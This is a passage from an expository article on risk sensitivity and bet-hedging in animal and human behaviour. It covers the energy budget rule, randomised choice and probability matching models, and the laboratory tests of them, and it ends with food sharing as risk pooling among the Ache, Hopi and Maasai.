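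Two meta-analyses, by Sharoni Shafir in 2000 and by Elke Weber and colleagues in 2004, examined how strong preferences were instead of counting successes and failures. According to *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* (Buchkremer and Reinhold, 2010), they found that preferences grew stronger as the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) increased. An even chance of none or six seeds has a coefficient of 1, and an even chance of 10 or 16 has a coefficient of about 0.23, although the spread in seeds is the same. The energy budget rule gives no obvious reason for this pattern, since the bird's survival depends on its total by dusk, not on the proportional spread of each reward.

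Houston and Rosenström consider these reviews out of date, except the 2013 one, which covers only the energy budget rule. They list 15 studies in which animals preferred an even chance of a large or small amount to receiving the average for certain. The subjects included rats, pigeons, macaques, gorillas and people. Preferences also vary within a species. Rhesus macaques have often gambled in laboratory tasks but avoided risk when they foraged in a large enclosure. Among Siberian jays, breeding birds preferred high variance, while unrelated subordinates preferred low variance.

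### Tests on people

Experimenters cannot starve people, so they usually use points instead of food and a deadline instead of nightfall. In one small experiment, four adults had to finish five trials within a time limit, or their points would not count towards a payment. They chose between fixed and variable trial lengths, and their choices fitted the rule, although animal experiments with variable delays had failed to support it. *Sex differences in risk sensitivity under positive and negative budgets* describes a similar test with two computer icons, one worth a fixed number of points and one worth a variable number. Men chose the variable icon on a negative budget and the fixed one on a positive budget.

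These results show that people can respond sensibly to an artificial threshold. They are weaker evidence for an evolved response to hunger, because people can work out the best strategy from the instructions or from experience with the task.

Experiments with blood glucose come closer to actual hunger. In a meta-analysis, low glucose on average increased risk-taking for food but not for other rewards, although the results for other rewards varied between studies. This fits a rule specific to food better than a general tendency to gamble when deprived. However, few people risk starving overnight, so the original model does not describe most people's situation well.

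In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle use a "desperation threshold" to reconcile the theory that poor people avoid risk because they cannot absorb losses with the theory that they take risks because they have little left to lose. Someone who can just cover basic needs should be careful, while someone who cannot should gamble. De Courson and colleagues found that poverty was associated with both behaviours. Other researchers have used the energy budget rule to explain why people treat losses differently from gains, but Houston and Rosenström reject this link.

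### Inexact memory and recent rewards

Some biologists think that risk sensitivity is a side effect of how animals perceive, remember and learn. This could explain why animals respond to variability even if the energy budget rule fails in most experiments.

One such explanation draws on Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference between two stimuli is proportional to their size. It is easier to tell one seed from two than 20 from 21. In a model that Kacelnik developed with Juan Carlos Reboreda, an animal's memory of an amount or a delay has an error proportional to its size. To choose between two options, the animal retrieves one remembered value for each and takes the better one.

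Suppose the junco choosing between four seeds and an even chance of one or seven remembers each amount with a standard deviation of 40 per cent of that amount, as estimated for starlings. It remembers one seed fairly exactly, so it remembers one as more than four only about 3 per cent of the time. It remembers seven much less exactly, so it remembers seven as more than four only about 82 per cent of the time. On average it therefore picks the variable station about 43 per cent of the time. When the choice is between a fixed wait of four seconds and a wait of one or seven, the bird picks the wait it remembers as shorter, so the same calculation gives a 57 per cent preference for the variable option. The model thus explains, as the energy budget rule does not, why animals tend to avoid variable amounts and seek variable delays.

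But the 43 per cent figure is the same at any temperature. Hunger might make the bird's memory more or less exact, but this could only strengthen or weaken its aversion to variable amounts, not reverse it. The model therefore cannot explain why the juncos chose the variable station 60 per cent of the time in the cold. It always predicts risk aversion when the variable option offers two equally likely amounts with the same mean as the safe option, so it also conflicts with the 15 studies of risk-seeking that Houston and Rosenström list.

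Another version of the argument assumes that perceived size grows more slowly than actual size. The average perceived size of one and seven seeds is then less than the perceived size of four, so the animal should prefer four. Houston and Rosenström object that this works only if animals average their perceptions, which nobody has established. The evolutionary argument does not depend on this, because it averages over surviving animals rather than perceptions.

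Learning explains the effect of delays more exactly. An animal associates a signal with food more strongly if the food follows quickly, and the strength of the association is roughly proportional to one divided by the delay. For waits of 5 or 15 seconds, the average of 1/5 and 1/15 is 1/7.5, so the signal should be as attractive as one with a fixed wait of 7.5 seconds, the harmonic mean. Kacelnik and Bateson report that animals are indifferent at about this point. The model of inexact memory predicts indifference at the geometric mean, about 8.7 seconds.

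Learning and the energy budget rule also predict different behavior after a win. Under the rule, a hungry bird that has just won is closer to its threshold, so it has more reason to choose the safer option. If it learns mainly from recent rewards, it should return to the option that just gave it food. Rats, monkeys and people often stay with a variable option after a good outcome and leave it after a bad one. Houston and Rosenström show that a sequential version of the energy budget rule never predicts leaving after a loss, and they consider sequences of choices better evidence than averages over many choices.

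Learning does not always produce caution, however. Suppose an option yields either nothing or two units of food, with equal probability, and the animal gives more weight to recent outcomes. It will value the option at nearly two units if all the twos come last, and at nearly nothing if all the zeros come last. An animal free to stop sampling may also abandon an option after early bad luck and never find out that it was as good as the alternative. Buchkremer and Reinhold obtained risk sensitivity in a model in which selection favoured only a high rate of food gain.

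Some apparent risk aversion may be a response to the rate of energy gain rather than to variability. Bees take longer to empty a flower that holds more nectar, so two sets of flowers with the same average volume can yield energy at different rates. Experiments that varied the concentration of nectar but kept its volume fixed found no risk sensitivity in bees.

### Replies to the failed tests

Defenders of the rule answer that the same behaviour can have both a mechanism and an evolutionary function. Shafir proposed that the energy budget determines whether an animal seeks or avoids risk, while perception determines how strong that preference is. Lim and colleagues adopt this view and add that most tests treat the rule as all or nothing, although the advantage of following it depends on how close the animal is to the threshold.

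In the two-patch example, choosing the variable patch lowers a bird's chance of survival by 21 percentage points if it needs 290 seeds, but by only about two if it needs 240, so selection against the wrong choice is much weaker in the second case. Selection is also weak far below the threshold, where neither patch is likely to save the bird. Lim and colleagues therefore expect clear preferences near the threshold and allow for indifference, or even the wrong preference, further away. This could explain many of the failures, especially in large animals. But it would be a strong defence only if experimenters measured the distance to the threshold in advance, because otherwise almost any result would fit it.

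It is also hard to reconcile with one of the rule's best results. Caraco's hungriest juncos in 1981 needed 602 more seeds and were on course for 270. The larger reward was never more than twice the average, so a bird that won every gamble at that pace would have collected at most 540, and the longer waits after large rewards would have reduced that total. Gambling could not have brought these birds up to the threshold, yet they preferred the variable station in 19 of 20 experiments. They may have followed a rule of thumb that helps in the wild, where luck can still make up a shortfall. To test this, researchers would need to know which signs of hunger a junco responds to, and in 1996 Kacelnik and Bateson wrote that nobody knew how animals assess their energy reserves.

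## Why selection can favour randomised choice, from 1982

In Cohen's model of dormant seeds, a type does best when some of its seeds germinate and others wait. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan argued in 1982 that selection can favour similar splits in many other traits, including behaviour, and called the idea "adaptive coin-flipping". It is a form of bet-hedging in which every member of a type inherits the same odds, and chance determines which option each one takes.

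*How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) uses rabbits to explain why selection can favour randomised choice. Half of all winters, at random, are snowy, and the rabbits cannot predict which. A white population triples in a snowy winter and keeps its size in a snowless one, while a dark population does the opposite. Over ten years with five winters of each kind, an all-white population multiplies by 3⁵ = 243, and so does an all-dark one. A population that enters every winter half white and half dark doubles each year whatever the weather, so it multiplies by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

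A rabbit has two offspring on average whether its coat is white, dark or decided by a coin toss, so randomising doesn't benefit the individual. The type that randomises still gains, because its members' coin tosses are independent, which removes the shared variation from its growth. If all the rabbits took their colour from the same random cue, they would all match or all mismatch the weather, and the advantage would disappear.

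A mixture of rabbits with genes for white coats and rabbits with genes for dark coats would not have the advantage either. If it started half and half, it would be three-quarters white after one snowy winter, and nothing would restore the balance. Over the ten years each half, and therefore the whole population, would multiply by 243. Cooper concludes that the genes must fix only the odds of each colour. The coin could be a random event during development or, for behaviour, an arbitrary cue that the animal acts on by instinct. Offspring inherit the odds but not the result of the toss, so each generation starts again with the same mixture.

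Animals can also cope with an uncertain environment by being moderately good at everything. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) contrasts such generalists with types that produce several kinds of specialist. Grey rabbits with 1.9 offspring every winter would multiply faster than the all-white and all-dark types, whose geometric mean is √3 ≈ 1.73, but more slowly than the coin-flippers.

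The two options need not have opposite results every year. In another of Cooper's examples, some birds migrate and others stay for the winter. Each group triples in a good season and stays the same size in a bad one, and conditions are the same in both places in six years out of ten. Over ten years, a type that splits evenly between migrating and staying grows 432-fold, while a type whose members all migrate or all stay grows 243-fold.

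### Giving some members the worse option

A type may even gain by giving some of its members an option that is worse on average. Suppose dark rabbits multiply by only 2 in snowless winters. They then average 1.5 offspring against 2 for white ones, but the type still does best with a coin that makes one rabbit in four dark. It multiplies by 2.5 in snowy winters and 1.25 in snowless ones, or by 298 over the ten years, while an all-white type still multiplies by 243.

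Cooper describes accepting this gamble as a kind of altruism that does not depend on kinship or on favours returned. A selfish mutant that is always white cannot take over, because its numbers grow 1.2 times as fast as the rest in snowy winters but 0.8 times as fast in snowless ones, and 1.2 × 0.8 is less than 1.

Alan Grafen gave a different interpretation in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999). He treated the geometric-mean rule as a principle about populations and looked for something that an individual could maximise. Relative fitness is one such measure, and it leads to the same mixture. A dark rabbit has 0.4 times the population's average number of offspring after a snowy winter and 1.6 times the average after a snowless one. The mean of these is 1, the same as for a white rabbit, so dark rabbits sacrifice nothing by this measure.

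The economist Theodore Bergstrom applied similar reasoning to food storage in 1997. Squirrels and rats must decide how much to hoard without knowing how long the winter will last. *Storage for Good Times and Bad* argues that selection will probably produce random differences in attitudes to shared risk, even among genetically identical animals.

In an invented example, a squirrel with a small hoard leaves two offspring after a short winter and starves in a long one. A squirrel with a large hoard leaves one offspring in either case, because the extra gathering exposes it to predators. One winter in five is long. If a share s of the type keeps small hoards, the type multiplies by 1 + s after a short winter and by 1 − s after a long one, and its long-run growth is highest when s is 0.6. In the best type, therefore, 40 per cent of members keep large hoards even though only 20 per cent of winters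 are long, and the type grows by about 21 per cent a generation.

An observer might call one of these squirrels bold and another cautious, but would find no genetic difference between them. Bergstrom later returned to the subject in *On the evolution of hoarding, risk-taking, and wealth distribution*, which covers individual as well as shared risks and considers what the theory implies for human attitudes to risk.

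### How matching the odds maximises growth

Brennan and Lo generalised coin-flipping into a model of choice between two actions, a and b. Each individual chooses once in its life, and everyone who chooses the same action shares its risk. A type is defined by the probability f that its members choose a. In a large population, a fraction f of them choose a in each generation.

In the simplest case, one action is right in each of two states of the environment. With probability p, action a yields m offspring and b yields none. With probability 1 − p, b yields m and a yields none. The type then multiplies by mf in the first state and by m(1 − f) in the second, so its long-run growth rate is

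ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The slope of this expression with respect to f is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p. The fastest-growing type chooses each action as often as that action turns out to be right. Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching.

Suppose *a* is right 70 per cent of the time and a right choice yields three offspring. An individual that always chooses *a* can expect 2.1 offspring, while one that matches, choosing *a* 70 per cent of the time, can expect 1.74. But if every member of a type always chooses *a*, the type dies out the first time *b* is right, and its chance of lasting ten generations is under 3 per cent. Over the long run, the matching type grows by a factor of about 1.63 per generation.

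The number m multiplies growth equally whatever the members do, so it does not affect the best share, but it determines whether the type survives. With these odds, even the matching type would shrink towards extinction if a right choice yielded fewer than about 1.84 offspring.

None of this applies to individual risk. If each animal's environment were drawn separately, a type whose members all chose option a would multiply by 2.1 every generation and eventually far outnumber the matching type.

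### When the odds are the wrong guide

Exact matching depends on a wrong choice yielding no offspring. If a wrong choice yields one offspring and a right choice yields three, the type multiplies by 1 + 2f when a is right and by 3 − 2f when b is right. Growth is then highest at f = 2p − ½, so with p = 0.7 the best share choosing a is 0.9. When p is 0.75 or higher, growth is highest if all members choose a. The table shows both cases for p = 0.7, with three offspring for a right choice in each.

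| Share choosing the likelier action | Average offspring per member (wrong choice yields 0) | Growth factor of the type (wrong choice yields 0) | Average offspring per member (wrong choice yields 1) | Growth factor of the type (wrong choice yields 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.74 | 1.63 | 2.16 | 2.13 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.40 | 2.32 | 2.17 |
| 100% | 2.10 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.16 |

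When a wrong choice still leaves one offspring, the members that choose a keep the type alive through a bad generation, so fewer members need to choose b. Getting the share that chooses b slightly wrong also does much less harm.

For any payoffs h for the right choice and l for the wrong one, the best share choosing the likelier action is [ph − (1 − p)l]/(h − l), capped at 1. It reaches 1 when p is at least h/(h + l). With payoffs of 2 and 1, for example, everyone should choose the likelier action once its probability reaches two thirds.

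Brennan and Lo also cover cases without this symmetry. The best behaviour then depends on the ratio of a's offspring to b's in each state. If the ratios are similar, one action is best for everyone. If a is far better in one state and far worse in the other, the best share is close to the probability of the first state. They suggest that this could explain why animals and people match probabilities in some experiments but not others. They also note that if conditions changed so that one action became best for all, a varied population would become uniform over generations. This could look like learning or coordination to an observer, although no individual had learned anything.

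The same model covers a choice between a shared gamble and a sure number of offspring. Suppose the sure option gives three offspring, and the gamble gives two or 4.5 with equal probability. Brennan and Lo calculate that the type should split equally between the two options. The gamble's average is 3.25, and they call the extra 0.25 over the sure option an evolutionary risk premium. The geometric mean of 2 and 4.5 is 3, so a type whose members all gambled would grow as fast as one whose members all played safe, and a type that divides its members between the options can outgrow both.

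### Different attitudes in place of coin tosses

Under expected utility theory, an individual takes the better of two unequal options, so deliberately tossing a coin between them does not fit the theory. Heller and Nehama asked whether a type could achieve the best mixture of choices without its members tossing coins. In their model, each member has a fixed attitude to shared risk and always chooses accordingly, but attitudes differ between members.

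In their example, each member of a type either has two offspring for certain or takes a gamble with even odds of one or five, and all who gamble in a generation get the same result. If a share α of the type gambles, the type multiplies by 2 + 3α in good generations and 2 − α in bad ones. The geometric mean of these is highest at α = ⅔, when the type multiplies by 4 or 4/3 and the mean is about 2.31. The mean would be √5 ≈ 2.24 if everyone gambled and 2 if everyone played safe. If all members had the same logarithmic utility, they would all gamble, since √5 is more than 2, and the type would miss the best mixture.

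The best share of members to gamble depends on the sure amount. If nobody gambles, each generation multiplies by the same number, so growth rises if one member switches to a gamble with a higher arithmetic mean than the sure amount. The gamble's mean is 3, so some members should gamble as long as the sure amount is below 3.

Suppose instead that everyone gambles and one member switches to a sure 2. In a bad generation it gains one offspring, which is 100 per cent of the average number at that time. In a good generation it loses three, which is 60 per cent of the average. The gain outweighs the loss, so the switch raises the type's growth. If the sure amount were 5/3, the harmonic mean of 1 and 5, the gain and the loss would each be two thirds of the average and cancel out. Heller and Nehama prove that, in general, everyone should gamble if the sure amount is no higher than the gamble's harmonic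 mean, no one should if it is at least the arithmetic mean, and the type's members should split between the two options if it is in between.

In the best population, the boldest member therefore values every shared gamble at its arithmetic mean (a relative risk aversion of 0), and the most cautious member values it at its harmonic mean (a relative risk aversion of 2). The members in between have complicated preferences that violate expected utility theory, but a population does nearly as well if each member has constant relative risk aversion, with values spread evenly from 0 to 2. In that population, members with a value below about 1.35 take the gamble on one or five. They make up 67 per cent of the population, almost exactly the ideal two thirds.

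Heller and Nehama tested this substitute in a simulation of 10.7 million choices between a sure amount and a random two-outcome gamble. The table shows how much lower the growth factor was than in the best possible population.

| Population | Growth lost |
|---|---|
| All always gamble | 30.2% |
| All always play safe | 29.8% |
| All have relative risk aversion 0 | 7.7% |
| All have relative risk aversion 2 | 7.6% |
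| All have relative risk aversion 1 | 2.1% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 2 | 0.14% |

The even spread has an advantage of about 2 per cent per generation over logarithmic utility for all, which would make its population more than seven times as large after 100 generations. More complicated preferences could gain the remaining 0.14 per cent, but Heller and Nehama think the mental effort would outweigh so small a gain, although they do not model that effort. Thirty other distributions of gambles gave similar results.

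As with the rabbits, the differences between members must come from a single genotype expressed to varying degrees. If cautious and bold members passed on their own attitudes, the mixture would shift after every good or bad generation.

In this solution, members always choose between one shared gamble and a sure amount. Differences in risk aversion can replace coin-flipping in that case, but not in the two-state problem, and this limit matters for probability matching. In the two-state problem, both actions are gambles on the same prizes and differ only in their odds, so anyone who prefers more offspring to fewer will choose the action more likely to succeed, however cautious they are. Utility maximisers with every degree of risk aversion would therefore all make the same choice, and if the wrong action yields nothing, they would all die in the first unlucky generation.

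Heller and Nehama cite life insurance data in which about 80 per cent of the population had relative risk aversion between 0 and 2. This fits their range but supports it only weakly. The data concern money rather than offspring, although Heller and Nehama consider it plausible that people apply to money attitudes that evolved for offspring. The death of one insured person is also mostly an individual risk, towards which everyone should be neutral under their model.

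### Guessing games in the laboratory

Psychologists first documented probability matching in the early 1950s. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly guesses which of two outcomes will come next, and one comes up at random 70 per cent of the time. Always guessing the likelier outcome is right 70 per cent of the time, but many people guess it only about 70 per cent of the time, which makes them right about 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Researchers have reported similar behaviour in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and monkeys, though they have also found exceptions.

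In *To maximize or randomize?* (2021), Lo, Marlowe and Zhang report the first experimental test of Brennan and Lo's model. They recruited 82 volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In each of 200 rounds, a participant guessed whether a computer would show a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt. One of the two appeared 70 per cent of the time, but the participants did not know the odds. A right guess always earned two virtual dollars, worth ten US cents. A wrong guess earned some participants nothing and others one virtual dollar.

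Someone who wants to earn as much as possible should always guess the likelier picture, whether wrong guesses earn nothing or one. If payoffs were offspring and the risk were shared, the model would predict that 70 per cent of guesses are for the likelier picture when wrong guesses earn nothing. It would predict 100 per cent when they earn one, because that picture's probability, 0.7, is above the threshold of two thirds.

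Lo and colleagues excluded seven people who failed a simple attention test and dropped the first 50 rounds, in which participants were still learning the odds. Among the remaining 75, those who earned nothing for a wrong guess switched between pictures more often, as the model predicts (z = 2.01, p = 0.022 in a one-sided test). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education in statistics and other characteristics.

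The numbers fit the model less well. The median participant guessed right 129 times out of 200, roughly midway between the 116 or so expected from exact matching and the 140 or so expected from always choosing the likelier picture. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that people did not behave exactly as the model predicts, and attribute this to the many other influences on reproductive success. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the payoff effect, but it had only one fairly small sample.

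The model also does not apply directly to this game. Each participant saw separately drawn pictures, so the risk was individual, and Lo and colleagues have to assume that people carried over a habit formed under shared risk. The game also differs from the model in the number of choices. Individuals in the model choose once in a lifetime, while the participants chose 200 times and their earnings accumulated. Even if all of them had seen the same pictures, someone who always guessed the likelier one would have been right about 140 times, give or take six or seven, so there would have been hardly any shared risk to hedge against. For the evolutionary account to hold, people must also have treated each guess as if it were their only one.

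### Patterns, effort and mistaken hedging

Another explanation is that people look for patterns. If the sequence of pictures had a hidden order, someone who discovered it could predict every picture, and any good guess at the order would include both pictures in about the proportions in which they appear. Matching would then be a by-product of looking for patterns, which is useful wherever events are not random.

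The participants' reports offer some support. Lo and colleagues found that 44 per cent believed they had noticed a pattern, although there was none, and they switched more often. One participant kept choosing Pitt until he had appeared at least six times in a row, and then chose Jolie. The payoff effect was clear only among participants who said they had used a strategy. This suggests the switching was deliberate, but people may also report a pattern afterwards to make sense of guesses they made for other reasons.

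A search for patterns does not obviously explain why the payoff for wrong guesses matters. Perhaps earning nothing frustrates people more than earning a little, so they search harder, but the experiment did not test this.

Explanations based on limited effort treat matching as a quick, intuitive answer that people abandon if they think about the problem for long enough. The experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. A right guess earned two virtual dollars more than a wrong one under the first scheme but only one more under the second, so people had more reason to think carefully under the first. Yet they switched more under that scheme. Participants who had taken classes in probability or statistics also switched more. Maximising can also be the low-effort choice. One participant who always chose Pitt explained that it "minimizes thinking effort and time to click."

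However, the stakes were very small. Over 200 rounds, always guessing the more likely picture instead of matching would have earned an extra $2.40 under the first scheme and $1.20 under the second, which may be too little to affect how hard people think.

How people picture a series of events may matter more than effort. Three experiments in *Banking on a Bad Bet* linked matching to expectations about a whole sequence. Someone who expects about seven Jolies and three Pitts in the next ten rounds may guess in the same proportions, without noticing that this gets them fewer right answers. People matched less in conditions designed to make such expectations less likely or less relevant. Rubinstein (2002) connected matching with a broader habit of varying choices across several decisions, even when one choice is best in all of them.

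The evidence closest to the evolutionary account comes from *Does correlation matter in probability matching?* (2024), by the economist Jing Zhou. If people randomise by mistake or because they like variety, they should do so equally often whether the two options tend to pay off together or at opposite times. If they are trying to hedge, they should randomise most when one option pays exactly when the other fails, as in the guessing game. Zhou varied this correlation and concluded that a large majority of participants randomised deliberately, because they thought they could hedge.

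The opportunity to hedge was an illusion for the people Zhou observed, because choosing at random between two bets does not protect someone who holds only one of them. It would protect a type with many members, because they would be spread across both bets. An inherited tendency to hedge would therefore produce this behaviour, but so would a rule learned from ordinary life, where people reduce their risk by splitting their savings or planting two crops.

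Changing the payoffs could separate the evolutionary account from some of its rivals. Suppose a right guess earned three virtual dollars and a wrong one earned one, instead of two and nothing. A right guess would still earn two dollars more than a wrong one, so the incentive to think would be the same, and the sequence of pictures would not change. But when the likelier picture has a 70 per cent chance of appearing, the model predicts that the share of guesses for it would rise from 0.7 to 0.9.

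## Food sharing among hunter-gatherers as risk pooling, from 1985

An animal that forages alone bears all of its bad luck, but people can share what they catch. In 1985 the anthropologists Hillard Kaplan and Kim Hill published detailed measurements of food sharing among the Ache, hunter-gatherers in the forests of eastern Paraguay. In *From Forest to Reservation*, Gurven, Hill and Kaplan (2002) reanalysed the data and noted that an Ache man brought back about 4 kg of meat per day of hunting on average, but killed nothing on about 40 per cent of days.

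### The arithmetic of a pool

Suppose, for simplicity, that a hunter gets nothing on 40 per cent of days and 6.7 kg on all others. The average is 4 kg and the standard deviation about 3.3 kg. If n hunters put their catches together and divide them equally, each share is the average of n catches. When their luck is independent, the variance of a share is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one hunter's catch. When any two catches have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a share is

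ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

The second term shrinks as more hunters join, but the first stays the same however many there are.

| Hunters in the pool | Standard deviation of a share, independent luck | Standard deviation of a share, correlation 0.2 | Chance that nobody catches anything, independent luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.27 kg | 3.27 kg | 40% |
| 2 | 2.31 kg | 2.53 kg | 16% |
| 5 | 1.46 kg | 1.96 kg | 1% |
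| 10 | 1.03 kg | 1.73 kg | 0.01% |
| Very many | 0 | 1.46 kg | 0 |

When five hunters with independent luck pool their food, the variance in each one's share falls by 80 per cent, and with ten hunters it falls by 90 per cent. If their luck has a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls by no more than 80 per cent, however many hunters pool their food. Ache hunters probably had partly correlated luck, since men working together took about 60 per cent of the game.

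In 1986, Bruce Winterhalder simulated foragers who met six kinds of prey at random intervals. He found that sharing reduces risk even in small groups if the correlation between members' success is low or negative. Winterhalder, Lu and Tucker (1999) acknowledge in *Risk-sensitive adaptive tactics* that the simulations were flawed because they covered only six of the 64 possible combinations of prey. Tucker later found several other combinations that protected a forager better than any of those six. The simulations may understate how much lone foragers can reduce their risk by changing their diet.

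Small pools are also practical because members can keep track of one another. *The Behavioral Ecology of Food Sharing among North Siberian Foragers* predicts that people who share to reduce risk will do so in fairly small groups of regular partners. A 2023 computer model, in *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation*, searched for networks that gave everyone equal access to food and kept each individual's risk low. When food was scarce and uncertain, the best networks consisted of close clusters around one or more hunters. These clusters appeared only when the model searched for both properties at once.

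### Inside one camp and between camps

Sharing food within a camp raises the camp's growth because food has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit adds fewer offspring than the last. Sharing does not change the total amount of food, so if each unit yielded one offspring, it would not change the camp's growth. In the earlier example, foragers find one or nine units of food, and their number of offspring is the square root of what they eat. Those who eat only their own food multiply by 2.00, while those who pool with many others eat about five units each and multiply by 2.24, as they would if they had taken no risk.

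Within a camp, sharing food largely turns individual risk into shared risk. Everyone who eats from the same pot has the same good and bad days, although the bad days are much milder than they would be without sharing. If a drought halves every hunter's catch, it also halves every share.

The claim is stronger for exchange between distant camps with separate weather. Two camps that pool their food and divide it equally per head gain in the same way as the earlier type that spread its offspring evenly between two valleys, although only the food has to move. If many camps pooled their food this way, a drought in one place would reduce each person's share only slightly. Exchange could not soften a drought across the whole region. Stored food could, but the Ache ate most of their food within 24 hours.

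A single household can also spread its risks over several places. Winterhalder and colleagues describe Carol Goland's research on 19 farming families in the Peruvian Andes, who scattered their crops over many small plots. One family needed 3,100 kg of potatoes per hectare and harvested an average of 4,477 kg from eight fields. If it had farmed only one of those locations, it could have harvested between 958 kg and 11,818 kg. Scattering required extra walking and carrying, which raised the resources used from 4 to 7.5 per cent of production.

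### Who ate whose food among the Ache

Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, in *Food Sharing among Ache Hunter-Gatherers of Eastern Paraguay*, report on nine foraging trips between October 1981 and May 1982. They spent 81 days in the forest with bands of 15 to 28 people. About 5,500 times, they recorded who was eating, what the food was, and who had acquired it. They then compared these records with what they would expect if food went to people at random.

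Hunters ate from their own kills 50 times, against an expected 108. Wives ate from their husbands' kills 104 times, against an expected 102, and there was no clear bias towards the hunters' children either. But women ate food they had gathered themselves 305 times, against an expected 75, and children got more of the food their parents gathered than expected by chance. A taboo may have helped to spread the meat, since the Ache believed that a good hunter who ate his own kill would lose his ability to hunt.

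On the four trips with the most systematic records, families gave other families 89 per cent of their meat, 87 per cent of their honey, 70 per cent of their fruit and 59 per cent of their insect larvae, according to Gurven and colleagues. If the seven or so families on a trip had divided food equally, each would have given away about 85 per cent. Meat and honey came in large packages, averaging about 6 kg, but families gave away more of their meat even after the researchers adjusted for package size.

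This is roughly what risk pooling predicts, because game is the least predictable food. Gurven and colleagues also studied an Ache settlement in 1998, where crops supplied 80 per cent of the calories. A typical food item there went to 9 per cent of the other families, compared with 41 per cent in the forest. However, the settlement was much larger, and its families still gave away 78 per cent of their crops. Manioc and maize are far more predictable than armadillos, so protection against bad luck cannot be the only reason the Ache share.

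### Herders who give to those in need

Sharing food equally can do harm when each household needs a minimum amount to survive. If two households each need three sacks of maize and harvest four and one, equal shares leave both with too little. Michelle Hegmon simulated this problem for Hopi farmers in the American Southwest. Over 20 simulated years, 46 per cent of households survived if they did not share, and 73 per cent if they pooled everything. If each household met its own needs first and pooled only the surplus, 92 per cent survived.

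The archaeologists Timothy Kohler and Carla Van West applied similar reasoning to villages in the Mesa Verde region between 901 and 1300. They predicted that households would cooperate when harvests were adequate and withdraw when harvests were very poor, much as a hungry junco gambles when it expects to fall short of the food it needs. The record of settlement and climate fitted this prediction well, although it cannot show directly why households left.

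Maasai herders in East Africa have a form of giving, called *osotua* (literally "umbilical cord"), that protects the giver. It links pairs of people who may ask each other for help after a drought, a disease or a theft. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Athena Aktipis sums up its rules as "ask only if in need, give if you are asked and able". Suppose a family needs 60 cattle to survive. A herder with 90 would give 20 to a partner with 40, and both families would survive. A herder with 65 could spare only five, too few to save the partner. Dividing the cattle equally would leave each family with about 52, and neither would survive.

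Aktipis and colleagues first simulated pairs of herders whose animals suffered random disasters. Herds survived longer under *osotua* rules than with no gifts or with random gifts. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) then compared *osotua*, in which herders give according to need, with *esile*, a Maasai system of debts that herders must repay. *Osotua* led to more risk pooling, higher survival and more equal wealth. A likely reason is that a debt can fall due while the borrower's herd is still small.

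*Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks* points out that the early simulations assumed disasters struck randomly chosen individuals. This assumption made the risk individual and favoured any system of mutual help. A drought that hits both partners leaves neither able to give, so the simulations apply better to theft and local disease than to the worst droughts.

### Why give the meat away?

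A hunter may give away nine tenths of an animal as insurance, but Gurven and colleagues stress that sharing could lower risk under all the main explanations for it. Evidence that sharing steadies people's diets therefore does not show why they share.

Support of kin explains part of the sharing of gathered food but little of the sharing of meat, which showed no bias towards the hunter's family. Reciprocity, in which people give in order to receive later, also explains the sharing of gathered food better than the sharing of meat. Gurven and colleagues tested this by measuring whether a family that ate more than its expected share of another family's food also supplied more in return. For gathered food and honey in the forest, each extra meal in one direction went with 0.78 extra meals in the other. For meat the figure was −0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and among distantly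 related or unrelated families it was −0.28. Families with meat mostly gave it to families without it.

That pattern fits an explanation called tolerated theft. The last few kilograms of a large carcass are worth little to a hunter who has eaten but a great deal to a hungry neighbour, so the hunter has little reason to defend them. People should then share less when many of them have the same food, and the Ache did. For each additional item of the same kind that a camp acquired in a day, the proportion given away fell by about 3 percentage points. But tolerated theft does not easily explain why families collected so much plant food and honey. They kept about 1,500 to 2,000 calories from a package of such food, even if it contained 20,000. If they had only expected to lose the surplus, they could have collected less. Gurven and colleagues conclude that people often gathered food to give it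 away.

Hawkes (1993), in *Why Hunter-Gatherers Work*, argues that the insurance explanation fails for the Ache, the !Kung of southern Africa and the Hadza of Tanzania. On this account, hunters would lose more than they gained by refusing to share a large animal, so meat becomes a public good, available even to people who contribute nothing. One explanation for why anyone still hunts, which *Showing off* tests on the Ache, is that men choose game because many people will eat it and treat the hunter favourably in return. *Hadza meat sharing* reaches a similar conclusion from Tanzanian data. A successful Hadza hunter does not control who gets the meat, and sharing does not follow the pattern expected if people were exchanging shares to reduce risk. Hunters may instead gain standing as desirable neighbours.

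Defenders of risk pooling reply that these tests define repayment too narrowly. Gurven (2004), in *Why Do Foragers Share*, shows that Ache who share with one another at the settlement are more likely to go on forest trips together. A gift of meat in the forest might therefore earn a return weeks later, in another food. Gurven also argues for forms of reciprocity looser than strict tit-for-tat. This is reasonable, since insurance pays out according to bad luck rather than recent contributions. In the forest, families that supplied more meat also received a larger proportion of the food others shared, which suggests some return over a whole trip. But the theory becomes harder to distinguish from display as it allows longer delays and more kinds of return, because display is also supposed to bring hunters some later benefit.

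### How pooling changes the best attitude to risk

The dispute over motives matters less for attitudes to risk, because a hunter who can count on a share of other people's meat can get through a bad day whatever the givers' reasons. Winterhalder concluded from the 1986 simulations that foragers who pool their food at the end of the day can pursue the prey with the highest average return, even if it often escapes them. Winterhalder and colleagues cite the Kubo of Papua New Guinea as an example.

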